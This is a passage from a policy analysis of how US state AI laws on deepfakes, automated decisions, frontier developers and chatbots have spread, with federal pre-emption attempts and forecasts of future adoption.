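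Maryland, the ninth state, may have learned from California. Its 2026 law prohibits certain deepfakes even if they are labeled. Prosecutors must show that the person acted knowingly or recklessly, with an aim such as influencing a vote, and harmed a voter or meant to. Mendez had suggested that a state could target "false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion, or intimidation". Maryland's election officials can ask a court to order the removal of misinformation, but they cannot seek an order against services that host other people's posts, which avoids the conflict with Section 230. The law closely fits these lessons from California, but similar Maryland bills had failed in 2024 and 2025, and the final wording could have other origins.

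Powers Gardner and Cleland expect more of these laws to fail, partly because the laws define a technology. A narrow definition lets a deceiver switch to another tool, and a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing. Some states avoid this problem by not mentioning AI.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed a law on sexual deepfakes while states were still adopting their own. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, six years and two months after Virginia's law. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since May 2026, it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a report. Victims cannot sue under the act, though a separate bill that Rosen discusses, the DEFIANCE Act, would let them.

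Thirty-one states already had a similar crime, according to MultiState's *Congress Follows the States in Criminalizing Sexual Deepfakes*, and WashU Law notes that the federal act does not pre-empt their laws. Congress had taken almost exactly as long to act on spam, but its spam law displaced most of the state rules. The outcomes probably differed because few legitimate businesses publish fake sexual images of real people, so no industry needed relief from the state deepfake laws as email marketers had from California's spam ban.

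States continued to pass laws on intimate deepfakes after the federal act. Public Citizen's *Tracker* showed four states without one in October 2025, and two of them, Alaska and Missouri, had passed one by July 2026. Congress has not passed a law on election deepfakes. As of June 2026, federal law did not regulate deepfake political advertisements, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

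## State laws on automated decisions and frontier AI developers

Automated decision laws and frontier developer laws both place duties on companies, unlike most deepfake laws, but they have spread very differently. Automated decision laws cover businesses that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado enacted the first general one on 17 May 2024 but replaced it two years later, before it had taken effect, and no other state had copied it by then. Frontier developer laws place safety or transparency duties on the few companies that build the most capable AI models. California enacted the first on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed within ten months.

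### Colorado's first act

Colorado's SB 24-205 grew out of a Connecticut bill, SB 2. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in April 2024, but it died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Colorado's legislators passed their version first, much as Virginia had enacted a privacy law based on a bill that failed in Washington state.

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, which made or substantially influenced important decisions about education, employment, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems and businesses that used them had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" against groups such as racial minorities or older people. Businesses using the systems also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's effects every year.

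Governor Jared Polis signed the act but said it created a "complex compliance regime" and asked legislators to amend it. He soon formed a working group on revisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on revisions in their 2025 session. That May, Polis, the state's attorney general and several other leading politicians asked them to delay the act until January 2027, according to a later court complaint by xAI (2026). In a special session that August, legislators approved a shorter delay, from February to 30 June 2026.

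Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). It made six constitutional claims, including that the act restricted its freedom of speech. It also argued that the act treated people unequally, because it exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Justice Department (2026) joined the suit on 24 April and also argued that the act treated people unequally. Proskauer (2026) believed this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law since President Trump's December 2025 executive order on such laws.

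Colorado's attorney general agreed to a court order of 27 April that stopped him from enforcing the act, or any replacement passed that session, until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

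The lawsuit probably did more to hasten the repeal than to cause it. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the first act, and businesses had lobbied for them throughout. The 30 June start date would have forced legislators to decide that spring in any case. The suit may have had more influence on the details. The new text omits the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026).

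### What Colorado dropped

The 2026 act regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a decision about someone. It removes most of the duties to look for and prevent discrimination but keeps most of the duties to tell people what happened.

| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk management programme | Yes | Dropped |
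| Impact assessments | Yes | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Exemption for efforts to increase diversity | Yes | Dropped |
| Technical documentation from developers | Yes | Kept |
| Notice that a business is using the technology | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Kept, with a 30-day deadline |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Kept |
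| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new list of covered decisions also leaves out legal services. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws. The 2026 act adds rules for dividing fault between a developer and the business that used its system, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

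EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticised the loss of safety and testing requirements. Without them, nobody has to check whether hiring software rejects one group more often than another, though a rejected applicant can learn that software played a part and ask for a person to review the decision. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

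The legislature's website gives 14 May 2026 as the new act's effective date, but its duties begin on 1 January 2027, the month that Polis and others had asked for in 2025. Even then, the attorney general may be unable to enforce them, because the April court order also covers the replacement act and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. The order, as reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), gives xAI 28 days to request its injunction after the attorney general finishes writing rules under the act, although Davis Wright Tremaine expected the request by 11 June. The docket listed no request by 16 November.

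### Virginia, Texas and Connecticut

Virginia nearly became the second state with a Colorado-style act. Its legislature passed HB 2094 in February 2025. Like Colorado's act, the bill required reasonable care and impact assessments, but it defined the systems it covered more narrowly. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March 2025, arguing that it would drive away investment and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination. If he had signed it that day, the adoption lag between the two states would have been ten months.

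Texas began with a similar bill, HB 1709, but enacted a quite different one, HB 149. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, violate constitutional rights or produce sexual images of children. A worse result for one group does not by itself prove that intent. Private employers and lenders therefore have no general duty to test their systems, which was the main burden in Colorado's first act.

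Connecticut's Senate passed another version of SB 2 in 2025, but it died in the House again. The state enacted a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had also lobbied against Vietnam's AI law, asked Governor Lamont on 7 May to veto SB 5, arguing that it risked a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

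Texas followed Colorado after 13 months, and Connecticut did so after about two years, if any broad AI statute that applies to private companies counts. The count looks much lower if it includes only laws that share Colorado's design. Morrison Foerster (2026) judged in mid-May 2026 that Colorado's approach, in both its original and revised forms, was still distinct because other states regulated particular industries or uses. By contrast, Washington and Minnesota followed Utah's Digital Signature Act before it fell out of favour.

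Counting only AI acts like Colorado's understates how far states regulate automated decisions, because it leaves out privacy laws and agency regulations. Most state privacy laws limit profiling used for such decisions. California's privacy agency has gone further, with regulations that will let people opt out of some automated decisions in advance, while Colorado's 2026 act mostly gives people rights after an unfavourable decision.

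Governors did more than legislatures to stop the Colorado model, and their resistance was bipartisan. Polis and Lamont, both Democrats, and Youngkin, a Republican, all worried about the burden on business, perhaps because the model would have affected so many businesses. Any employer, bank, insurer or hospital that used AI to screen people could have had to run a compliance programme, and many of them had no part in building the software.

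### A veto in California and three frontier laws

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers also ended in a veto. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill would also have put duties on companies that supply computing power.

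Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and commissioned a report from outside experts. Their final report, published in June 2025, emphasised transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which left out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the duties on computing companies. Like SB 1047, it singles out the largest models, so that objection cannot have been the whole reason for the veto.

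The table compares SB 53 with the two laws that followed, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Lag from California | – | Under 3 months | 9–10 months |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
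| Companies with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
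| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Annual, from 2028 |

A safety framework is a document explaining how a company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. The laws cover catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

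California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's legislature voted for fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million as a condition of signing. A company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford the smaller fines. The published framework may matter more, because regulators, journalists and the company's own staff can use it to check the company's conduct.

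New York only partly copied California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but Hochul then demanded amendments based on California's law, and much of the final text came from it. She signed the act less than three months after Newsom signed SB 53, a lag that mostly reflects how long she took to negotiate. Illinois better shows how soon a state can respond to another's law. It acted in the first legislative session after California and New York, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes its bill as building on theirs.

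Illinois also adopted a requirement that California and New York had dropped. CSIS reports that California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that New York removed a similar duty from the RAISE Act. Both states now only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois requires an independent auditor to review whether a company is following its own safety policies. According to another Morrison Foerster bulletin, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), no state had previously required annual audits of this kind. States that adopted breach notification laws later also often passed stricter versions than earlier adopters had.

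Frontier laws cost companies less than one might expect. Twenty leading AI companies had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic proposed its own transparency law in 2025. CSIS concludes that states enacted the bills that mirrored existing industry practice, while heavier ones failed. AEI usually favours light regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can reuse most of its California framework in New York and Illinois, so each new law of this type adds little cost. Audits are an exception, at least when the first state requires them.

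A new AI model may have helped the Illinois bill pass. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release. Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 the following month. One state is too few to show that Mythos was a triggering event, and the earlier laws are enough to explain the bill's contents.

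Democrats controlled the governorship and legislature in all three states when the governors signed the bills. That fits the party pattern that DellaVigna and Kim found for the 2010s, although the Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

### Bills that failed or are pending

A list of enacted laws leaves out most of the attempts. The table gives the closest relatives of the Colorado and California acts.

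| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024 and 2025) | Automated decisions | Passed the Senate twice, died in the House |
| California AB 2930 (2024) | Automated decisions | Died without a final vote |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025) | Automated decisions | Vetoed |
| Texas HB 1709 (2025) | Automated decisions | Gave way to the narrower HB 149 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Frontier developers | Vetoed |
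| Michigan HB 4668 | Frontier developers | Pending |
| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Frontier developers | Pending |

Michigan's bill would require audits, as Illinois does, while the Massachusetts bill would only require developers to disclose whether they had used outside evaluators. In June 2026, CSIS described Michigan's bill as far from approval. Both bills will lapse when the legislatures' two-year terms end around the new year, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

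### Chatbots and children

Chatbot laws have spread faster than laws on automated decisions or frontier AI developers. Utah regulated mental health chatbots in March 2025. In May, New York required AI "companions" to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not human. Maine acted in June, California in October, and Georgia in the spring of 2026, bringing the total to at least five states in about fourteen months. ABC News reported in June 2026 that a growing number of states under both parties were restricting how chatbots deal with people, especially children, so the true number is higher. California has since enacted several more bills on chatbots and digital replicas (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Four states (Utah, Texas, Louisiana and California) also passed a related child-safety law,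 which makes app stores check users' ages, in under seven months of 2025. Lawsuits by parents who blamed chatbots for their children's suicides had drawn attention to the issue from late 2024, and few politicians wanted to defend the products. The White House also said that it would not target state laws protecting children.

### Federal attempts to stop state AI laws

Congress and the White House have tried repeatedly since 2025 to restrain state AI laws.

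| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November 2025 | Similar language, proposed for the annual defence bill | Left out |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but no court has struck down a state law under it |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for a federal law | Recommendations only |
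| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Never enacted, and partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | Still a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |

The House had passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of President Trump's main budget bill. The Senate voted to remove it on 1 July, after objections from governors and attorneys general in both parties. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Republican leaders were promoting similar language by November. When that also failed, Trump signed the executive order.

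The main argument for pre-emption, as with privacy, is the cost of complying with many different laws. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that replacing state laws with a federal standard would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The counts are also a poor measure of the compliance burden, because many of the 131 laws concern deepfakes or the government's own use of AI. By contrast, CSIS argues that state experiments show Congress which rules can win support.

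### What an executive order can do to state law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal officials and cannot repeal or suspend a state statute or stop a legislature from passing a new one. Under the US Constitution, a federal statute overrides a conflicting state law, as does a regulation that an agency issues with authority from Congress, but a president's preference does not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who directs EPIC, made this argument against the order within days. EPIC campaigns against pre-emption, but its position here is ordinary constitutional law.

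The president can still use federal officials to put pressure on states. Order 14365 does this mainly in three ways:

- **Lawsuits.** The attorney general had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. It can ask a court to strike one down, but the court must find that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.
- **Money.** States with "onerous" AI laws lose access to some funds from a federal broadband programme. Such conditions are lawful only as far as the statute that created the programme allows.
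- **Agencies.** The order asked the FTC to explain when federal consumer law displaces state AI laws. The FTC's proposed statement, which its two commissioners approved for public comment, suggests that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme. A policy statement of this kind tells companies how the agency reads the law, but courts need not agree.

The order has had little visible effect on the number of state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's policy director told ABC News in June that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including some from Republicans. Illinois and Connecticut both enacted major laws after the order. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of onerous state laws by 11 March but had not done so by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI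 Act*.

Colorado is the main exception. The Justice Department took part in xAI's suit over the state's AI act, which ABC News overlooked when it reported that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law. The department argued that the act was unconstitutional, not that federal law displaced it, and Colorado rewrote the act before any judge ruled. A lawsuit can therefore influence a legislature without a judgment, particularly where the governor already wants to change the law.

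### The bills of 2026

A statute would have the legal force that the executive order lacks. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year limit on state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

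People who studied the draft disagreed about how much state law it would displace. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the frontier laws that states had already passed. Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping pre-emption (*Congress Should Do Something*). The two views are compatible if the draft would mainly have blocked future laws or laws on other subjects.

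The sponsors then turned the frontier provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as California's. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill includes a power to restrict a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. No state frontier law has penalties that large.

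As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Even if the bill left these three laws in place, it would prevent other states from copying them. It would not stop states from regulating businesses that use AI, protecting children or setting rules for their own purchases, so Colorado's act and most chatbot laws would probably survive.

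On 19 November Trahan published an outline, though not yet the full text, of a revised version that would change the clause to "floor preemption". States could keep or pass laws stricter than the federal one, and only weaker laws would be preempted. The CAN-SPAM Act, by contrast, displaced California's stricter ban on spam. Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep its audits if they went beyond the federal ones, but industry would get less of the uniformity it wants. Somebody would also have to decide which of two differently designed laws was stricter.

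None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee this summer had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

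## What the cases imply for the timing of AI legislation

According to AEI's October 2026 survey, California, New York and Illinois are still the only states with a frontier developer law. Most legislatures reconvene in January 2027. Estimates based on earlier technology laws differ widely on how many more states will act and by when, so the forecast depends heavily on which earlier laws the frontier laws resemble.

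### The state record in one table

Each adoption rate below covers the period from the first full calendar year after the first enactment until every state has acted, Congress has displaced the laws, or 2026 arrives. After California enacted its breach notification law, for example, the 49 other states could have followed in each of 2003, 2004 and 2005. Twenty-seven could still do so in 2006, 16 in 2007, and so on down to two in 2018. These yearly counts add up to 240 opportunities, of which states took 49, or 20 per cent.

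| Kind of law | First enactment | 10th state | 25th state | States so far | Annual adoption rate | How the spread ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic signatures (UETA) | 1999 | Under 1 year | About 2 years | 49 | 29% (47 of 163) | Only New York missing |
| Anti-spam | July 1997 | About 2 years | Just under 5 years | 36 | 16% (35 of about 215) | Displaced by Congress, 2003 |
| Breach notification | September 2002 | 2.7 years | 3.5 years | 50 | 20% (49 of 240) | Complete, 2018 |
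| Comprehensive privacy | June 2018 | 5 years | Not reached | 23 | 6.5% (22 of 339) | Still spreading |
| Sexual deepfakes | March 2019 | About 4.3 years | About 5.3 years | 48 | 19% (46 of about 242) | Nearly complete |
| Election deepfakes | June 2019 | 4.8 years | 5.9 years | 33 | 11% (31 of 288) | Still spreading, two no longer in effect |
| General automated decisions | May 2024 | Not reached | Not reached | 1 | 0% (0 of 98) | Replaced by a lighter act, 2026 |
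| Companion chatbots | May 2025 | Under 14 months | Not reached | About 16 | 29% (14 of 48) | Still spreading |
| Frontier developers | September 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | 3 | 2% (1 of 48) | Still spreading |

For comparison, DellaVigna and Kim's baseline for state policies in general is 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a policy takes four years to reach the 10th state and about thirteen to reach the 25th.

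Some of these figures depend on the start date or the number of states counted. Measuring UETA's lags from Utah's act of 1995, instead of from the approval of the uniform text in July 1999, lowers its rate from 29 to 13 per cent. Using the count of 24 states with privacy laws in Privacy World's *Oklahoma Act Relating to Data Privacy* (2026), instead of 23, raises the privacy rate only from 6.5 to 6.8 per cent. The most important number in the breach notification record, the 22 laws of 2005, has independent support. Roll Call's *What's a Data Breach?* (2015) quotes the same figure from Pam Greenberg of the National Conference of State Legislatures.

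The chatbot row comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), which counts two companion chatbot laws in 2025, in New York and California, and 14 more states with such laws or similar ones by 1 July 2026. The 2025 count leaves out Utah's law on mental health chatbots and Maine's disclosure law. The chatbot and frontier law rates are each based on a single legislative season.

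### Quiet years and bursts

The average adoption rate rarely matches the rate in a given year. For breach notification laws, the rate averaged 20 per cent of the remaining states a year, but it was zero in the first two years and 45 per cent in the third. It was 20 per cent only in 2010, when one of the five remaining states acted. Three other kinds of law also spread slowly at first and then sped up.

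| Kind of law | Quiet start | Burst | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification | 2003–04: 0% (0 of 98) | 2005–08: 41% (43 of 104) | 2009–18: 16% (6 of 38) |
| Comprehensive privacy | 2019–22: 2% (4 of 194) | 2023–24: 17% (14 of 83) | 2025–26: 6.5% (4 of 62) |
| Election deepfakes | 2020–23: 2% (3 of 192) | 2024–26: 29% (28 of 96) | – |
| Sexual deepfakes | 2020–23: about 4% (8 of 180) | 2024–26: about 61% (38 of 62) | – |

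Choosing the dividing years with hindsight exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern is too strong to be an artefact. If each state had had an independent 20 per cent chance of passing a breach notification law each year, the chance that none would pass one in 2003 or 2004 would have been less than one in a billion.

The 2 per cent figure for frontier laws in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they will spread slowly, because laws that later spread nationwide had similar figures at the same age. It is equally weak evidence that adoption will soon surge, because laws that never spread also start with years of few adoptions.

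Observers find it hard to tell during a lull in legislation whether it will last. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Recent Lull in State Privacy Laws, Explained* (2026) left open whether the slow period for privacy laws would continue. Three more states enacted privacy laws within the next ten weeks.

### What seems to set the speed

The next table compares the laws on five features that might explain their speeds. Several entries are matters of judgement.

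| Kind of law | Triggering event | Cost to an organised industry | Party alignment | Ready text | Built on existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic signatures (UETA) | None | Almost none | None apparent | Official model law | Partly |
| Anti-spam | Growth of spam | Low until California's ban | Unclear | Earlier state laws | No |
| Breach notification | Breaches of 2005 | Low | None | California's | No |
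| Comprehensive privacy | None | Moderate | None | Virginia's | No |
| Sexual deepfakes | Scandals of 2023–24 | Almost none | None | Several | Mostly |
| Election deepfakes | Robocall and election of 2024 | Low | None | Several | Rarely |
| Companion chatbots | Lawsuits over suicides | Moderate | None | California's and New York's | Unclear |
| General automated decisions | None | High, across many industries | Opposed by governors of both parties | Connecticut's draft | No |
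| Frontier developers | None clear | Low, for a few companies | Democratic so far | California's | No |

A triggering event best explains when a law spreads. Breach notification, deepfake and chatbot laws all had one, while privacy laws had none and spread more slowly even in their fastest two years. UETA shows that a law can spread without a trigger if businesses want it and legislators have an official text.

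Cost seems to better explain whether a law spreads at all. The only high-cost case in the table is also the only one in which no state followed the first.

A ready text helps, but it cannot make a law popular. The four privacy laws of 2026 all broadly follow Virginia's approach, according to Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026), but privacy laws were still among the slowest in the table. The automated decision bills also had a shared text, but the coordination behind it produced only one law. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler, 2025) describes how Connecticut senator James Maroney brought together more than 100 legislators from over two dozen states in that effort.

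Legislatures adopt a new law faster when existing law has an obvious gap, as revenge porn statutes did for sexual deepfakes. When existing law already seems to cover the problem, opponents can argue that a new law is unnecessary, as Governor Youngkin did when he vetoed Virginia's automated decision bill.

Party alignment is the hardest feature to judge, because every law in the table that reached ten states had either support from both parties or no clear party pattern. DellaVigna and Kim's broader sample suggests that a law confined to one party's states can still spread quickly among them. If frontier AI laws stay in Democratic states, none of these nine cases will be a close precedent.

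Nine laws are too few to show which of five features matters most, and the features overlap. Laws that cost little tend to attract both parties, and a scandal makes a law harder to oppose, so the lack of opponents may explain a burst of adoptions after a scandal as much as the scandal itself does. A trigger is also easier to identify after a burst than before one. In 2003, a much larger breach than ChoicePoint's prompted no state to act.

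### The argument from privacy law to AI law

Lawyers most often propose comprehensive privacy laws as the reference class for AI laws. The law firm Constangy (2025) drew the parallel in April. At the start of 2020, 14 states had introduced privacy bills, but only three had enacted a new privacy law, and two of those were narrow. Within five years, a widely shared pattern for privacy laws had emerged. AI legislation seemed to be at the same early stage, since 18 states had proposed broad AI laws in 2024 and only three of them had enacted even a narrower version. Constangy expected many bills to fail at first, a few comprehensive laws to pass, and a consensus to form that would help other bills pass.

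According to Kohler, the rules on automated decisions in most state privacy laws formed a first layer of AI regulation before states began to regulate AI directly. Later AI laws will probably borrow from these rules, but the rules could also slow the spread of new AI laws, because a state with a good privacy law has less left to regulate.

Others doubt that AI needs a general law of its own. Youngkin's veto rested on that view, and Constangy, despite favouring the analogy with privacy, acknowledged that many states were fitting AI into existing law in a way they had not done with privacy. Constangy's *Back to the Future, Part II* adds that privacy bills settled on a common set of subjects, such as notice, consent and individual rights, while AI bills differed even on which systems to cover. Some dealt with high-risk decisions, some with generative AI and some with all AI.

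Events since then seem to favour the doubters. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. But it is too early to conclude that the analogy has failed. Two and a half years after California enacted its privacy law, no other state had one, and no other state had followed Colorado's AI act after the same interval. According to Constangy's second article, other states found California's privacy law too onerous and waited for the lighter laws of Virginia and Colorado. Colorado's 2026 act, or a lighter law from elsewhere, could yet become a similar model for automated decisions. The main difference is that California strengthened its privacy law in 2020, while Colorado removed most of its AI act before it took effect. Supporters of a new bill elsewhere have to explain why Colorado did this.

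The analogy fits frontier laws better, because California's lighter second bill gave other states a text to use. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois modelled its law, signed on 6 July, on California's and New York's. Virginia-style privacy laws reached ten states in less than two and a half years. At that pace, the tenth frontier law would arrive in early 2028.

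That would probably be too optimistic. Technology companies promoted Virginia's privacy text, but much of the industry's effort on AI has gone into asking Congress to displace state laws. Legislators also have rival texts to choose from. Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* notes that the conservative group ALEC has written model AI legislation and that the National Conference of State Legislatures has formed an AI working group. The bipartisan network that grew out of Maroney's group reached more than 200 legislators in over 45 states. Constangy reports that it stalled in 2025 after its convener, the Future of Privacy Forum, withdrew under pressure.

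### Frontier laws by the end of 2029

Forty-seven states have no frontier developer law. There will be three rounds of legislative sessions by the end of 2029, and the simplest forecast applies a constant rate to each. At 5 per cent, 2.4 of the 47 states act in 2027, leaving 44.6. Another 2.2 act in 2028 and 2.1 in 2029, for a total of 6.7. In general, if r is the annual adoption rate, the expected number of new states is

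47 × (1 − (1 − r)³)

| Rate taken from | Annual adoption rate | New states by end of 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in 2026 | 2% | 3 | 6 |
| State policies in general | 5% | 7 | 10 |
| Comprehensive privacy laws | 6.5% | 9 | 12 |
| Election deepfake laws | 11% | 14 | 17 |
| Breach notification laws | 20% | 23 | 26 |

Four legislatures have no regular session in 2028, but allowing for that lowers the totals by less than one state.

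A second method compares laws at the same age instead of using average rates. California's frontier law will be four and a quarter years old at the end of 2029. At that age, breach notification laws had reached 34 states, anti-spam laws about 20, sexual deepfake laws about 10, privacy laws 5 and election deepfake laws 4. The median is about 10, which matches the total from the general rate of 5 per cent. The comparison leaves out UETA because it had reached either no states or 43 at that age, depending on the start date used.

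Bills now in progress suggest a lower estimate. Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan all had bills of this general type in 2026, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, and Massachusetts had one too. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that year that could affect how private companies use or develop AI, and 20 of them, about one in ten, passed. At that rate, six bills a year would produce only about two more laws by the end of 2029. This is probably too low, since the number of bills usually rises once a few states have acted. Republicans control Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah, which suggests that frontier laws need not stay in Democratic states.

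Three adjustments are needed before any of these figures can serve as a forecast.

Of the five kinds of law compared by age, only breach notification had clearly begun its burst by four and a quarter years, which suggests about a one in five chance that frontier AI laws will begin theirs by that age. The most obvious trigger would be a serious accident or attack involving a frontier model. During a burst, frontier laws would probably spread at a rate between those of privacy laws (17 per cent) and election deepfake laws (29 per cent), because they cost the industry something but affect few companies.

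Congress could also stop the spread by pre-empting state laws. State laws on spam, breach notification, privacy and two kinds of deepfake have been exposed to that risk for a combined total of about 54 years, and Congress has broadly displaced only the anti-spam laws. That is a rate of about 2 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over three years. The risk for frontier laws is surely higher, because the White House wants pre-emption and both parties have sponsored a frontier bill.

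A federal law need not block stricter state laws, as the outline of the revised FRONTIER Act shows. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) notes that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, and argues that the elections could bring a federal standard while state laws continue to differ. Fifteen per cent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that Congress blocks new state frontier laws early enough to matter.

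The threat of pre-emption may already have affected state legislation. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws of any kind in 2026 by 1 July, down from 39 by the same date in 2025, although the number of laws fell only from 121 to 109. If the threat of losing federal broadband money had caused the fall, states with more at stake should have held back more. The states without new AI laws did have more at stake, with an average of $921 million against $742 million for the others, but California alone accounts for the difference, and it was expected to enact AI laws later in the year. A shift in subject is easier to see. Trump's order exempted child safety and data centres, but not frontier AI, from its campaign against state laws, and states were very active on both exempted subjects in 2026.

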